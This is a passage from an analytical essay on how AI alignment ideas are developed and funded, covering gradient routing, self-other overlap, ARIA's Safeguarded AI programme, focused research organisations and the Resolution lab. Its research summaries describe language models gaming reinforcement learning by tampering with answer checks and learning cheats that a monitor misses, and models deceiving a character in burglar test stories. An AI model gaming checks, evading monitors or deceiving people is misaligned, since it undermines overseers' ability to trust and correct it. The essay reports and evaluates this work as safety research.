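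| Roland and colleagues, 2026 | Eight people at AE Studio, two at Anthropic and one independent | Anthropic, for the scaling experiments | 26 million to 5 billion | Close to five filtered models for a fifth of the training cost, with LoRA about equal |

### A fourth team

Work on gradient routing has since returned to MATS. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking, the problem that inoculation prompting addresses. Developers often use an automatic monitor to catch a model cheating during reinforcement learning and penalise whatever it flags, but the penalties can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

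The team's method, GRAFT, does not change the reward and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters learn. When the monitor flags an attempt, only a set of added neurons learns from it, and the developer deletes these neurons afterwards. The team gave an 8-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles that required both a solution and the code to check it. The model could cheat by tampering with the check in several ways, but the monitor detected only one of them. Penalising the detected cheat eliminated it, but the model learned another and used it on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after the added neurons were deleted, and the model's success rate on a version of the puzzles with no way to cheat rose by about 16 percentage points.

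Inoculation prompting reduced but did not eliminate cheating in the same test, and it left the model worse at the puzzles than GRAFT did. The two methods did equally well in a variant where only half the prompts made cheating possible. Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of coding work that included cheating, and it never cheated afterwards, even when given prompts designed to make it cheat.

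This paper's authors include Turner (now at the nonprofit FAR AI), Cloud (now at Anthropic) and Woodworth, whom the 2024 team had thanked for his help with planning. No author is from AE Studio. Other researchers have started using the method in their own experiments. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied SGTM for different fractions of training to produce six models whose knowledge of biology was separated from their other knowledge to different degrees.

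### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap comes from research on empathy. Some neuroscientists think people feel for others partly because their brains represent another person's experience in much the same way as their own. Unusually altruistic people show more of this overlap when they see someone in distress, and people with psychopathic traits show less. AE Studio's team hoped increasing the overlap in AI systems would make them more honest.

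Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, turned this into a simple training objective. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training software runs both prompts through the model, records the activations (the numbers the network computes internally) at one layer, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference:

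loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

Here A_self and A_other are the activations for the two prompts. Nothing in this objective rewards an honest answer.

The main test uses a longer story about the same burglar. In it, the model and Bob are in a house with an expensive object in one room and a cheap one in another. The model wants to steal the expensive object and is the only one who knows where it is. Bob asks which room to go to, and sending him to the cheap object counts as deception. The team tested three open models on 250 versions of the story, using objects and rooms absent from training, and repeated the training five times for each model.

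| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After self-other overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability declined only slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores chatbots out of ten, Mistral stayed at about 7.3, and the other two models each lost just under half a point. All the training runs together took 65 minutes on one rented chip.

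The results also carried over to some new situations. In seven variations on the burglar story, with a different name, goal or form of question, average deception fell from 57% to 12% for Mistral, from 98% to 10% for Gemma and from 100% to below 1% for CalmeRys. The team then tried two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The two larger models, Gemma and CalmeRys, became almost completely honest in both, but Mistral still deceived the other character in nearly every treasure hunt and in 59% of the escape rooms.

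Before any training, Mistral's deception rate varied between 40% and 86% across the seven variations. In an earlier workshop abstract for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, the team reported a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same model. How often a small model "deceives" someone in these stories evidently depends a good deal on the set-up, so a drop of 50 points on one set of prompts may not mean much for another.

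The measurements of overlap are also mixed. In Mistral and CalmeRys, the two sets of activations moved closer together across the network. In Gemma, the team's first measure showed no change, so they tried a different set of layers and found a drop there. This may well be a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than a result on a measure chosen in advance.

The team also tested the idea on small agents that move around a simple simulated space. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, while the other can't tell and tends to follow. The researchers first rewarded the informed agent for luring its follower to the wrong landmark. When they added self-other overlap training while keeping that reward, the agent behaved nearly like one trained without any incentive to deceive. The amount of overlap also distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones without error when averaged over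 at least 500 episodes. A reliable internal sign of deception would be valuable even if the training method failed, but nobody knows whether this one would work in a language model.

### Objections and replies

Critics accept that the numbers fell and have mostly attacked the idea behind the method. Their most common objection is that a useful assistant has to distinguish itself from its user. When someone asks for a sandwich, the AI should make one for that person, not conclude that it wants a sandwich itself.

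In the burglar test, a model choosing a room for itself would pick the one with the expensive object. If training makes it treat Bob's question like its own, it will name the same room to Bob, and the answer will be honest because the model partly fails to distinguish Bob from itself. An example on AE Studio's website seems consistent with this. After training, the model sends Bob to the right room but then explains that "the plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." The answer is honest, but the explanation isn't what one would expect from a model that no longer tries to deceive people.

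Carauleanu and colleagues anticipated the worry and offered several replies. They changed only one layer and used task-specific prompts to leave other distinctions intact. They also checked whether the models could still identify where Bob believed an object was when he had seen it somewhere else. Mistral and Gemma were right every time, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time. In the experiment with simulated agents, they added a term that penalised the agent for straying too far from its previous behaviour, and they expected to add something similar for language models. These replies address the crude version of the objection, in which the model confuses who is who. One belief test can't show whether a model can keep every distinction it needs and lose only the ones that make it deceptive, so that question is still open.

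A second objection is that the effect might not last. Suppose overlap leads an AI to expect some reward when a person eats lunch. The person eats, no reward arrives, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the expectation a little. After many repetitions, the AI stops caring. A supporter of the idea has replied that people don't lose their empathy this way, so something in the brain must protect it, perhaps a tolerance for small losses. But he was unsure how this would work, and an AI would need the same protection. The experiment with simulated agents doesn't answer the objection, because the team kept applying the overlap training alongside the reward for deception. To test the objection, the team could stop the overlap training, keep rewarding deception and measure how long the agents stay honest.

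Other critics doubt that any such training would survive in an AI capable of thinking about its own goals. It would know that it is not the same as other people and might decide to undo the training. Supporters answer that methods which reward outward behaviour are easier to fake, while this one changes what happens inside the model. That is a fair point, but a model less able to hide its goals could still change them. Carauleanu and colleagues raise two related problems themselves. A model might deceive itself, or it might learn to respond strangely to the training prompts and behave as before everywhere else. They suggest using many rephrasings and translations of the prompts, and think that pressure to perform well would discourage both problems.

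They also planned to test the method on more realistic tasks and on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears. A method meant to prevent deception needs to pass tests like these, because doing well on burglar stories isn't enough. In their summary on AE Studio's website, Carauleanu and colleagues say they don't claim the findings extend to all forms of deception or to real deployments.

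Two years later, no independent team appears to have published a replication. The experiment takes only about an hour on one chip, which suggests that outside researchers either have not found the result important enough to check or have not published what they found. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) takes inspiration from the idea, but describes the method as "primarily intuition-driven" and dependent on first finding the right representations of self and other. Critics made a similar point to AE Studio in 2024, but *Artificial Empathy* favours the general approach and aims to derive something similar from first principles.

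### How much credit does the arrangement deserve?

GRAM is good evidence that engineers at a consultancy can take over someone else's idea and produce research that a frontier lab is willing to put its name to. It is much weaker evidence that this arrangement works better than the alternatives, because the three teams had different amounts of earlier work to build on. AE Studio's engineers began with a published method and adopted a technique from SGTM for training each part of the network separately. If they had started in 2024, they would have had to discover for themselves the damage that deletion causes, and MATS participants starting in 2026 would have had an easier time than the original four.

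The size of the models is a poor guide too, because what each team could afford explains the differences at least as well as how it was organised. Parameter counts fell between the first team and the second, then rose to 5 billion at AE Studio, when Anthropic supplied the computing power. GRAFT's 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models are larger still, but Ward and colleagues made them by adding small parts to existing open models, which costs far less than training from scratch.

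Alex Cloud worked on all four gradient routing papers, the last three of them from Anthropic. Cem Anil of Anthropic helped supervise SGTM and co-wrote GRAM, and Roland and colleagues thanked Shilov, Goldman-Wetzler and Ward for comments on their drafts. The idea did well in three different organisations, which may mean that keeping the originator involved matters more than who employs the engineers. But it could equally be that gradient routing was a good idea and would have done well with any competent team.

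Self-other overlap gives even less information about the organisational model, because its lead researcher worked at AE Studio. The main experiments were also small enough for one capable person to run. Since 2024, the idea has lacked a hard test and a replication by someone outside the company. A larger engineering team would have helped only with the test.

Both cases are also among the company's most visible projects, so they are unlikely to be typical. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the entry in the outside directory, lists two more papers alongside self-other overlap, one on how language models process text and another on what they report about subjective experience. Later teams have not built on either paper nearly as much as on gradient routing. The directory omits projects that AE Studio abandoned before publication. Nobody has given similar ideas to different kinds of team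 and compared the results, which would be expensive. AE Studio could start more cheaply by publishing a list of every outside idea it has taken on since 2023, with what it spent on each and what came of it.

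## How does a public agency turn theory into working tools?

A public research agency can let the person who supplies the idea also control the money, whereas an originator who works with AE Studio has little control over it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament set up to pursue technological breakthroughs, gives each programme director a budget. The director publishes a technical thesis arguing that something is possible and worth having, then splits the goal into parts and pays separate teams to work on each. Experts inside and outside the agency review the proposals, but the director recommends the winners and only has to justify the choice within the agency. The director can also redirect money during the programme.

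ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The Next Web (2024) called it the "brainchild" of its first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had researched AI safety before he joined the agency. Nearly all the public information about the programme comes from ARIA or teams it funds.

### The original idea

Developers mostly check an AI model's safety by testing it. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that testers can try only a limited number of situations, so a model that passes may still fail in others. He wanted a guarantee that covered every situation allowed by a mathematical model of the surroundings, and he called the system that would enforce it a gatekeeper.

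One of his examples was balancing an electricity grid. Engineers and AI assistants would start by writing a mathematical model of how the grid behaves, including what they are unsure about. They would then write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A powerful AI would train a controller for the grid and produce a proof that the controller meets the specification. Finding such a proof is hard, but a simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. If a check failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over. The guarantee would depend on the quality of the model and the specification, so people would have to audit both.

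Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would change the politics of AI. He used a simple game-theoretic model in which rivals decide whether to restrict superhuman AI to systems with such guarantees. In the model, cooperation was a rational choice if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

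### Who was to build what

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas called scaffolding, machine learning and applications. The scaffolding included the theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page about the theorists lists 22 projects, most at universities. The theorists' joint task was to define languages in which people and AI systems could write the models, specifications and proofs. Software firms would turn the theory into a working database and proof checker, with interfaces for people who aren't mathematicians. Social scientists would study who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

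A single nonprofit would do all the machine learning by adapting frontier models to write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train the controllers. The applications teams would try the results in industry. There were nine of these teams at first, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

| Part of the programme | Planned teams | Advertised funding |
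|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | Share of the remainder |
| Software and interfaces | 3 to 6 | £14.2 million |
| Social science | 2 to 6 | £3.4 million, with £1 million to follow |
| Machine learning | Up to 5 to prepare proposals, then 1 | £1 million, then £18 million |
| Applications | 9, narrowing to between 2 and 4 | Share of the remainder |

The remainder was at most about £21 million.

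ARIA's April 2025 call for machine-learning proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set out a timetable for the teams to pass work to one another. The software builders would agree their requirements with the machine-learning nonprofit by May 2026. That September, the theorists would give the builders a full definition of the language, which ARIA expected to be about as long as a dissertation. The builders would then have roughly a year to finish the software and hand it to the nonprofit to maintain. Meanwhile, the applications teams would supply benchmarks to judge the machine learning, and they would deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

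Theorists and programmers can easily misunderstand each other, and ARIA planned for this. In its call for software builders, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA said it would assess the builders of the database and proof checker after 12 months on how well they had extracted clear requirements from the theorists. It would wait until then to decide whether they should go on to build most of the software. It also planned joint workshops for the teams about every three months. After feedback on his first draft, Dalrymple moved the industrial users from last to second in the funding sequence so that they could influence the tools before anyone built them.

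### The cancelled award

The £18 million machine-learning grant was the largest in the plan. A method for making AI satisfy any specification would also work for people with harmful specifications, so ARIA wanted strict security and a board whose sole duty was to the public. It didn't expect companies or universities to meet these standards and barred them from holding the grant directly, although they could set up a separate nonprofit to do so. Many applicants therefore had to design a new organisation as well as a research plan.

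In spring 2025, ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing. Other teams could enter the main competition at their own expense. According to ARIA's call for full proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an application would be 30 to 50 pages long, with up to 40 pages on the organisation, including its legal form, board, security and long-term funding. Applicants also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning, and ideally letters from people who had agreed to join. ARIA had warned that it might choose nobody. The deadline was 1 October.

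ARIA called off the competition shortly before applications closed, apparently in September. Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had measured the same trend. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop, so a dedicated team would be much less valuable.

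Dalrymple had told two colleagues that ARIA would probably select no one. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said that until then it hadn't occurred to him to abandon the process so late. He quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

The £18 million went to the tooling instead. Dalrymple wanted to extend the tools beyond physical systems such as power grids to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. He also planned to release them openly so that frontier labs could train models with them. A proof checker gives a training signal that is hard to cheat, because a program must be correct in every case, not just the ones a tester tries.

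But the cancelled nonprofit had been central to the timetable. It was supposed to agree the builders' requirements, supply the AI assistants and maintain the software after the programme ended. General-purpose models can replace the assistants, but they can't own a codebase. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, lists maintaining the tools after the programme among its open questions.

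### The revised programme

Nora Ammann wrote the new thesis, dated May 2026, as programme director. She had been Safeguarded AI's technical specialist since before the programme began, and she took over as director when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. ARIA said the change did not affect the existing tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

By then, ARIA had also dropped its second round of funding for applications in physical systems. The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and the agency considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed the most dangerous models might not become openly available, but ARIA concluded that this assumption was false.

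Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The revised programme tries to make society more resilient instead. AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it, so she wants tools that let large numbers of agents produce formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. The tools must store programs and proofs in a form that agents can search, let many agents work at once, and reject any claimed theorem whose proof fails.

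The new applications are in cybersecurity. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a public letter inviting people to apply, Ammann (2026) argues that AI helps attackers and defenders find bugs about equally well, but defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Proofs have also been extremely labour-intensive, and she puts the effort of verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. HACMS, a DARPA programme, is a good precedent because it produced verified flight software that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

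This is a sensible programme, but it tests a different idea from the original one. A verified firewall would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether a gatekeeper can keep a superhuman AI within agreed limits. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme has only about a year left. She also acknowledges that how much AI agents can help her teams depends on how reliable and well aligned those agents are. The programme therefore now relies partly on other people's alignment work.

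### What it had produced by late 2026

The theory is the oldest part of the programme. By August 2026, ARIA had marked seven of the 22 projects as closed without giving reasons, so they may simply have ended as planned. Two of the theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April on combining mathematical certificates for parts of a system. In November, ARIA still said its teams were building and testing the toolkit, and it did not announce a finished version on its programme page.

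The startup HASH is one example of how an industrial team has used the money. Its staff interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved and picked out the most promising uses. They are now working with industrial partners on tests. HASH is also designing an interface called UHURA, which is meant to make the theory and software usable. Because the same company is helping to build the tools and learning what an industry needs from them, at least one of the handovers should be easier.

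HASH also had a head start. In its blog post *Safeguarded AI*, the company says that ARIA's requirements for the toolkit "closely track a stack we've been building for years", and that it recently released parts of this software separately. A programme can get working tools sooner by paying firms that already have some of the pieces, though the assessment of how well HASH's software fits is the company's own.

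The cybersecurity work has barely started. ARIA opened the call in May 2026 and has since announced eight projects, which share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks what they produce. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) gives the red team's award as £2 million to £3 million. Even a team that began in November 2026 would have time for only about seven sprints before the programme ends.

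It isn't clear how all this fits into £59 million. The original software, social-science and machine-learning planning budgets, the £18 million moved to tooling and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to almost that much, leaving almost nothing for the theorists and the first nine applications teams. Either some of these sums overlap, or ARIA has spent less than it advertised on some parts.

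### Was stopping the award a good decision?

Dalrymple's forecast looks good so far, at least for software. Ammann's letter describes a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 27% to 82% of the tasks, depending on which of three proof languages they used. A team at the Lean FRO, a focused research organisation, later used a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to translate the compression library zlib into the proof language Lean. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

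However, the cancelled nonprofit was also supposed to model uncertain physical systems and train controllers that provably stay within safety limits. Success with zlib is weak evidence that this can be done, because a compression program has an exact definition of correct behaviour and a power grid doesn't.

If the forecast was right, stopping early saved ARIA from spending £18 million and two years on abilities that labs were developing anyway. Dalrymple could act quickly because he was the originator and controlled the budget, and he needed only his superiors' agreement. At AE Studio, a research manager who loses faith in a project has to persuade an originator who may still believe in it.

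Part of the burden of this flexibility fell on the applicants. By the time ARIA cancelled, they had probably done most of the work on their proposals, and some had presumably asked funders for pledges and colleagues for commitments to join. ARIA had paid only a handful of teams to prepare. Applicants knew they might lose, and even that nobody might win, but they could reasonably have expected ARIA to read their applications. Dalrymple said in November that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. Some evidence of this progress must already have existed when ARIA invited full proposals in June, so a review then could have saved applicants a summer's work.

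No applicant appears to have published a reaction, and people who may want ARIA funding in future have good reason to keep complaints private. The grantees' public comments are about other problems. Ciaran Morinan of HASH said in an interview on the agency's website that large organisations can be slow to adopt new ways of working, and that his team hopes to persuade them with pilot projects (ARIA, 2026).

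The larger risk of the model is that so many teams depend on one person's forecast. ARIA limited the damage by honouring its existing contracts, but the nine applications teams lost the chance to compete for the next round in their own fields. A wrong forecast would have harmed them just as much. Appointing Ammann gave the programme continuity, but it also meant that the new director was revising a plan she had helped to shape. The eight-week sprints are a better safeguard, because a team can change its target every two months as AI improves instead of committing to one forecast for two years.

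ARIA could still check part of the forecast cheaply. It asked applicants to propose a measure of progress for each machine-learning objective, test existing tools on it, and predict how much general AI progress would improve the results by the end of 2027. If the teams it funded for preparatory work completed those tasks, ARIA could run today's models on the same measures and publish the results.

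## When does an idea need an organisation of its own?

Applicants for ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award had to design a whole nonprofit before they could begin the research. Anyone who starts an organisation similarly has to raise several years' money, hire people and find someone to run the payroll. An originator who works through a fellowship or AE Studio can skip nearly all of this. An idea therefore needs its own organisation only if it involves something a borrowed team can't handle. Founders have given two main reasons. One is that the field lacks a particular tool, which a full-time team will need years to build. The other is that several ideas need to develop side by side, with shared engineers, computing and security.

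### Building one missing tool

Focused research organisations (FROs) are meant for the first case. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to create them. According to its *About FROs*, each FRO starts with a grant of $20 million to $50 million, employs 10 to 30 or more people full-time and lasts three to seven years. Each is a nonprofit subsidiary of Convergent, which helps with governance and operations while the FRO's own executives run the work.

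The founders argue that universities rarely provide the teams of engineers needed to build a large tool or dataset, and that investors have little reason to pay for something everyone can use. Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, say they look for problems that no existing kind of organisation could solve, and that most science doesn't need an FRO. They estimate that the sciences have perhaps 100 to 200 suitable gaps. One of their FROs, E11 Bio, is trying to make it a hundred times cheaper to map the wiring of a brain.

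Convergent prefers gaps in the foundations of many other technologies, because filling them can have unexpected benefits. It picked out the proof language Lean early on because Lean helped mathematicians trust each other's proofs. Lean has since become important for proofs written by AI, including proofs about software.

An FRO also has to get people to use its product. Marblestone and Gamick write that a proof of concept isn't enough to spread even a very good tool, so an FRO has to do a kind of product development and build relationships with the people who might adopt it. This makes running an FRO different from building a prototype. FRO founders set points at which they might abandon the project, but generally start with much more confidence in the idea than Graziano's engineers had.

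### Scientists as managers

Before the first FROs launched, people worried that good scientists wouldn't join, because they would have to trade academic freedom for building infrastructure in an untested kind of organisation that offered neither tenure nor valuable shares. Marblestone and Gamick say this turned out to be only a minor obstacle. They have recruited heads of university departments and people who helped to found corporate laboratories, though big technology companies still outbid them for some senior posts. Recruiting for AI safety may be harder, since frontier labs often want the same people an alignment FRO would.

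Managing the recruits was more difficult. Some founders struggled to make important decisions quickly, to release results before they felt perfect, or to lead a team that kept growing and changing. Graduate schools rarely teach these skills. Convergent now advises founders to have an executive coach and to hire operational and technical leads with industry experience early. It also brings founders together to learn from each other, and now uses more flexible milestones than it first planned.

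AE Studio deals with the same problem by leaving the scientist in their old job and giving the project a research manager. An FRO founder, by contrast, has to become a manager, or at least learn to work closely with one. Some will enjoy this, but others will spend several years away from the research they are best at.

The planned ending is the most unusual part of the design. Convergent asks founders to think from the start about what will happen to the work after the FRO ends. A foundation might maintain the tool permanently, a government might support it, or a company might sell it. Each FRO also recruits a committee of experts to help spread what it makes. By autumn 2025 the first FROs were only beginning this transition, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

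### The ARIA residency

Convergent Research's work in Britain shows how an idea can become a focused research organisation (FRO). Its 2025 *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* invited proposals in fields that ARIA had chosen, including mathematics for safe AI. It offered successful teams a six-month residency, in which experienced founders would train them and help them plan several years' work. At the end, teams could pitch for full funding. Convergent received nearly 100 applications and took five teams.

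One of the five worked on hardware-enabled governance for AI, which means building features into chips or data centres that let outsiders check, for example, whether a data centre is running existing models or training a new one. This looks like a reasonable candidate for an FRO because it requires both hardware engineers and security researchers, and because a chip company may have little reason to develop a way for governments to check up on its customers.

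Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* listed "Hardware for trustworthy AI" among the pitches for December 2025, but neither of the two FROs that launched the following April was about AI. According to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), Echo Labs received £7 million to monitor and forecast the condition of ecosystems, and Meridial received £14 million to build a microscope that tracks connections in living brains. Both awards are below Convergent's usual minimum of $20 million. ARIA did not say why the hardware team was not included, and the team may have found support elsewhere.

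No FRO for alignment appears to have launched by late 2026. The Lean FRO comes closest, because verified software is now central to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, but Convergent chose Lean for its value to mathematics. In their 2025 article, Marblestone and Gamick listed controlling AI systems among the urgent problems for which they were investigating new FROs.

Evan Miyazono's career suggests there is some demand. In 2024 he ran Atlas Computing, a nonprofit with two staff that built small prototypes around Dalrymple's research agenda. He later became a research fellow at Convergent because he thought his work on formal verification and hardware governance made more sense at the scale of an FRO. Atlas now recruits other people to start organisations. Its *Incubated Founder* gives them six months to two years to turn a problem in AI risk into a plan with a team, likely users and a pitch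 for about $10 million. The first group will work on securing AI infrastructure, including protecting models from theft and tampering. Atlas says it would choose whatever form of organisation suits the problem, whether or not that is an FRO.

There may be no alignment FRO simply because there are few FROs of any kind. But an FRO is also a poor fit for most alignment ideas at the stage when their originators need help. An FRO founded for gradient routing in 2024 would have hired perhaps twenty people to build a tool around a method that still damaged the whole model. Two years later, they would have learned that LoRA did about as well in most tests. Researchers learned this for much less money from the four small projects that actually took place. An FRO makes more sense for equipment that many alignment researchers would use whichever idea turned out to be right, such as a toolkit for verifying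 software or a large collection of models with known hidden flaws.

### Resolution's case for size

In June 2026 a group of researchers announced Sequent, a large alignment laboratory with no planned end. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, after discovering that a formal verification start-up had taken the name Sequent about a month before the launch (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist and had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Resolution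 plans to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. Many will work together in Berkeley, California, and others will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

Like Dalrymple, the founders want stronger reasons to trust a model than testing can provide, before anyone trains it. Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms. None exists for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one. It plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

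The founders don't think any one of their approaches is very likely to work. They want to pursue several at once because partial success in one might fill a gap in another. One approach is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge decide who is right. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, but that doesn't help if ordinary training never leads the models to it. Learning theory could help to show where training leads. It could also identify when in training an intervention would have the most effect, and debate could help to decide what the intervention should be.

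The founders argue that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, they will have few opportunities to combine those ideas before superintelligence arrives. Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that superintelligence could come within two or three years, which would allow four to six exchanges. Researchers in one building could talk every day.

Gradient routing is a partial counterexample, because its teams exchanged early results and comments without a common employer. But they were all working on versions of one method and already knew some of the same people. A debate researcher and a singular learning theory researcher have less reason to read each other's drafts, and may take months to learn each other's terms. The argument for a shared building is stronger for them, although a long visit might provide much of the same benefit.

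The other arguments for size are more practical. Resolution expects some of the most capable models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and labs may refuse to share them with an outside group that lacks strong security. Much of the cost of good security is the same for five researchers as for fifty, so a large organisation can more easily afford it. A large organisation can also more easily afford engineers to build shared research software, which matters especially to Resolution because it hopes to automate much of its work. Resolution also expects to raise money more easily than a collection of small groups could.

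Security is the most convincing reason to be large, because a small group can't solve its security problem just by working harder. But researchers wouldn't necessarily need to share an employer, since a secure facility could serve several independent organisations, as the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster does for researchers who need chips. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with related organisations, but doesn't yet know whether the security requirements for access to frontier models would allow this.

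### Independent directors under one roof

Resolution's founders acknowledge that small alignment teams benefit from focus, leaders with strong opinions, distinct cultures and little time spent on coordination. To keep these advantages, Resolution gives a handful of research directors substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas. The directors report to Irving. The research areas depend partly on which directors agree to join.

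A large laboratory has reason to divide into teams, each with its own director. Sixty people form 1,770 possible pairs, more working relationships than anyone could keep up with. Six teams of ten have only 270 pairs within the teams and 15 between the directors. But the division removes most of the contact between research areas, which was a main reason for putting everyone together. Resolution will have to find ways to bring particular people from different teams together without filling their weeks with meetings, and the directors can't do all of this themselves.

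The first team to describe its position publicly is highly independent. It has five members, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, and continues the theoretical work on what minds and agents are that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit. Its current projects concern how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says that efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence are generally a higher priority than technical safety work. He also writes that the team's decision to join is not a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution, and that he had worried Resolution's automation work might speed up AI in general.

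It is a good sign that a new employee can publish this, but it also raises the question of what the team gains from membership. Gillen says Resolution may help the team use AI to work faster, which he thinks is uncertain but worth trying, and that the team gains the company of other theorists. A much looser partnership could provide the first benefit.

### Why not join a frontier lab?

A frontier lab already has the models, engineers and security that Resolution needs to acquire. The founders give two reasons for staying outside. They may discover that some approach to alignment can't work, and think they could warn people more loudly as an independent organisation. They also believe that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that a theorist who joined would struggle to stay away from urgent work on the next model.

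Both reasons are plausible. Irving told Reed that a useful result might show that one family of training methods works and another runs into a fundamental obstacle. An employee might find it awkward to publish a proof that undermined the company's own plan, although Resolution's founders don't give an example of this. The second reason fits the labs' preference for Iterators over Connectors in the 2024 MATS interviews.

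Irving goes further and says that many safety researchers at the labs should leave for governments or nonprofits, because each additional researcher now contributes less at a lab, though he says it would probably be bad if all of them left. He was recruiting for Resolution when he said this and had just left a government. His move doesn't fit his advice about government very well, since AISI lost its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team to Resolution.

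Resolution acknowledges a version of this problem. Experienced researchers who could help to found an organisation are scarce, and Resolution wants to hire them. At launch it had no plans to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring, and it worried that this could reduce their opportunities. But it plans to take interns and junior researchers later, which would help to replace some of the senior people it takes from elsewhere.

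### Progress by late 2026

Resolution has moved quickly on money and hiring. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Part of the grant depends on successful hiring and computing needs, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Besides Gillen's team, Resolution has advertised for a philosophy programme, so its work already extends beyond the combination of debate and learning theory that brought the founders together.

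None of this tests the argument for a large organisation. Results in the first few months will mostly come from projects the researchers began at AISI, Timaeus or elsewhere, and good theorists would probably have produced some of them anyway. A better test would be a result that depended on two of the research areas and neither group was already close to reaching. Resolution could make this easier to judge by recording where such projects began and who contributed to them.

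In an August 2026 debate transcribed by gustaf (*Transcript*, 2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told Irving he thought aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, the choice between one laboratory of 60 people and ten groups of six matters much less than either side in the argument about size thinks.

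Resolution is also not the only new institution of its kind. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, is a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, who hope to define safety properties precisely and design systems that provably have them. Like Resolution, it is interested in guarantees, but it has its own leaders and its own view of which mathematics will help. Having two such organisations will duplicate some work, but the whole approach won't depend on one group's judgement.

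### A smaller laboratory

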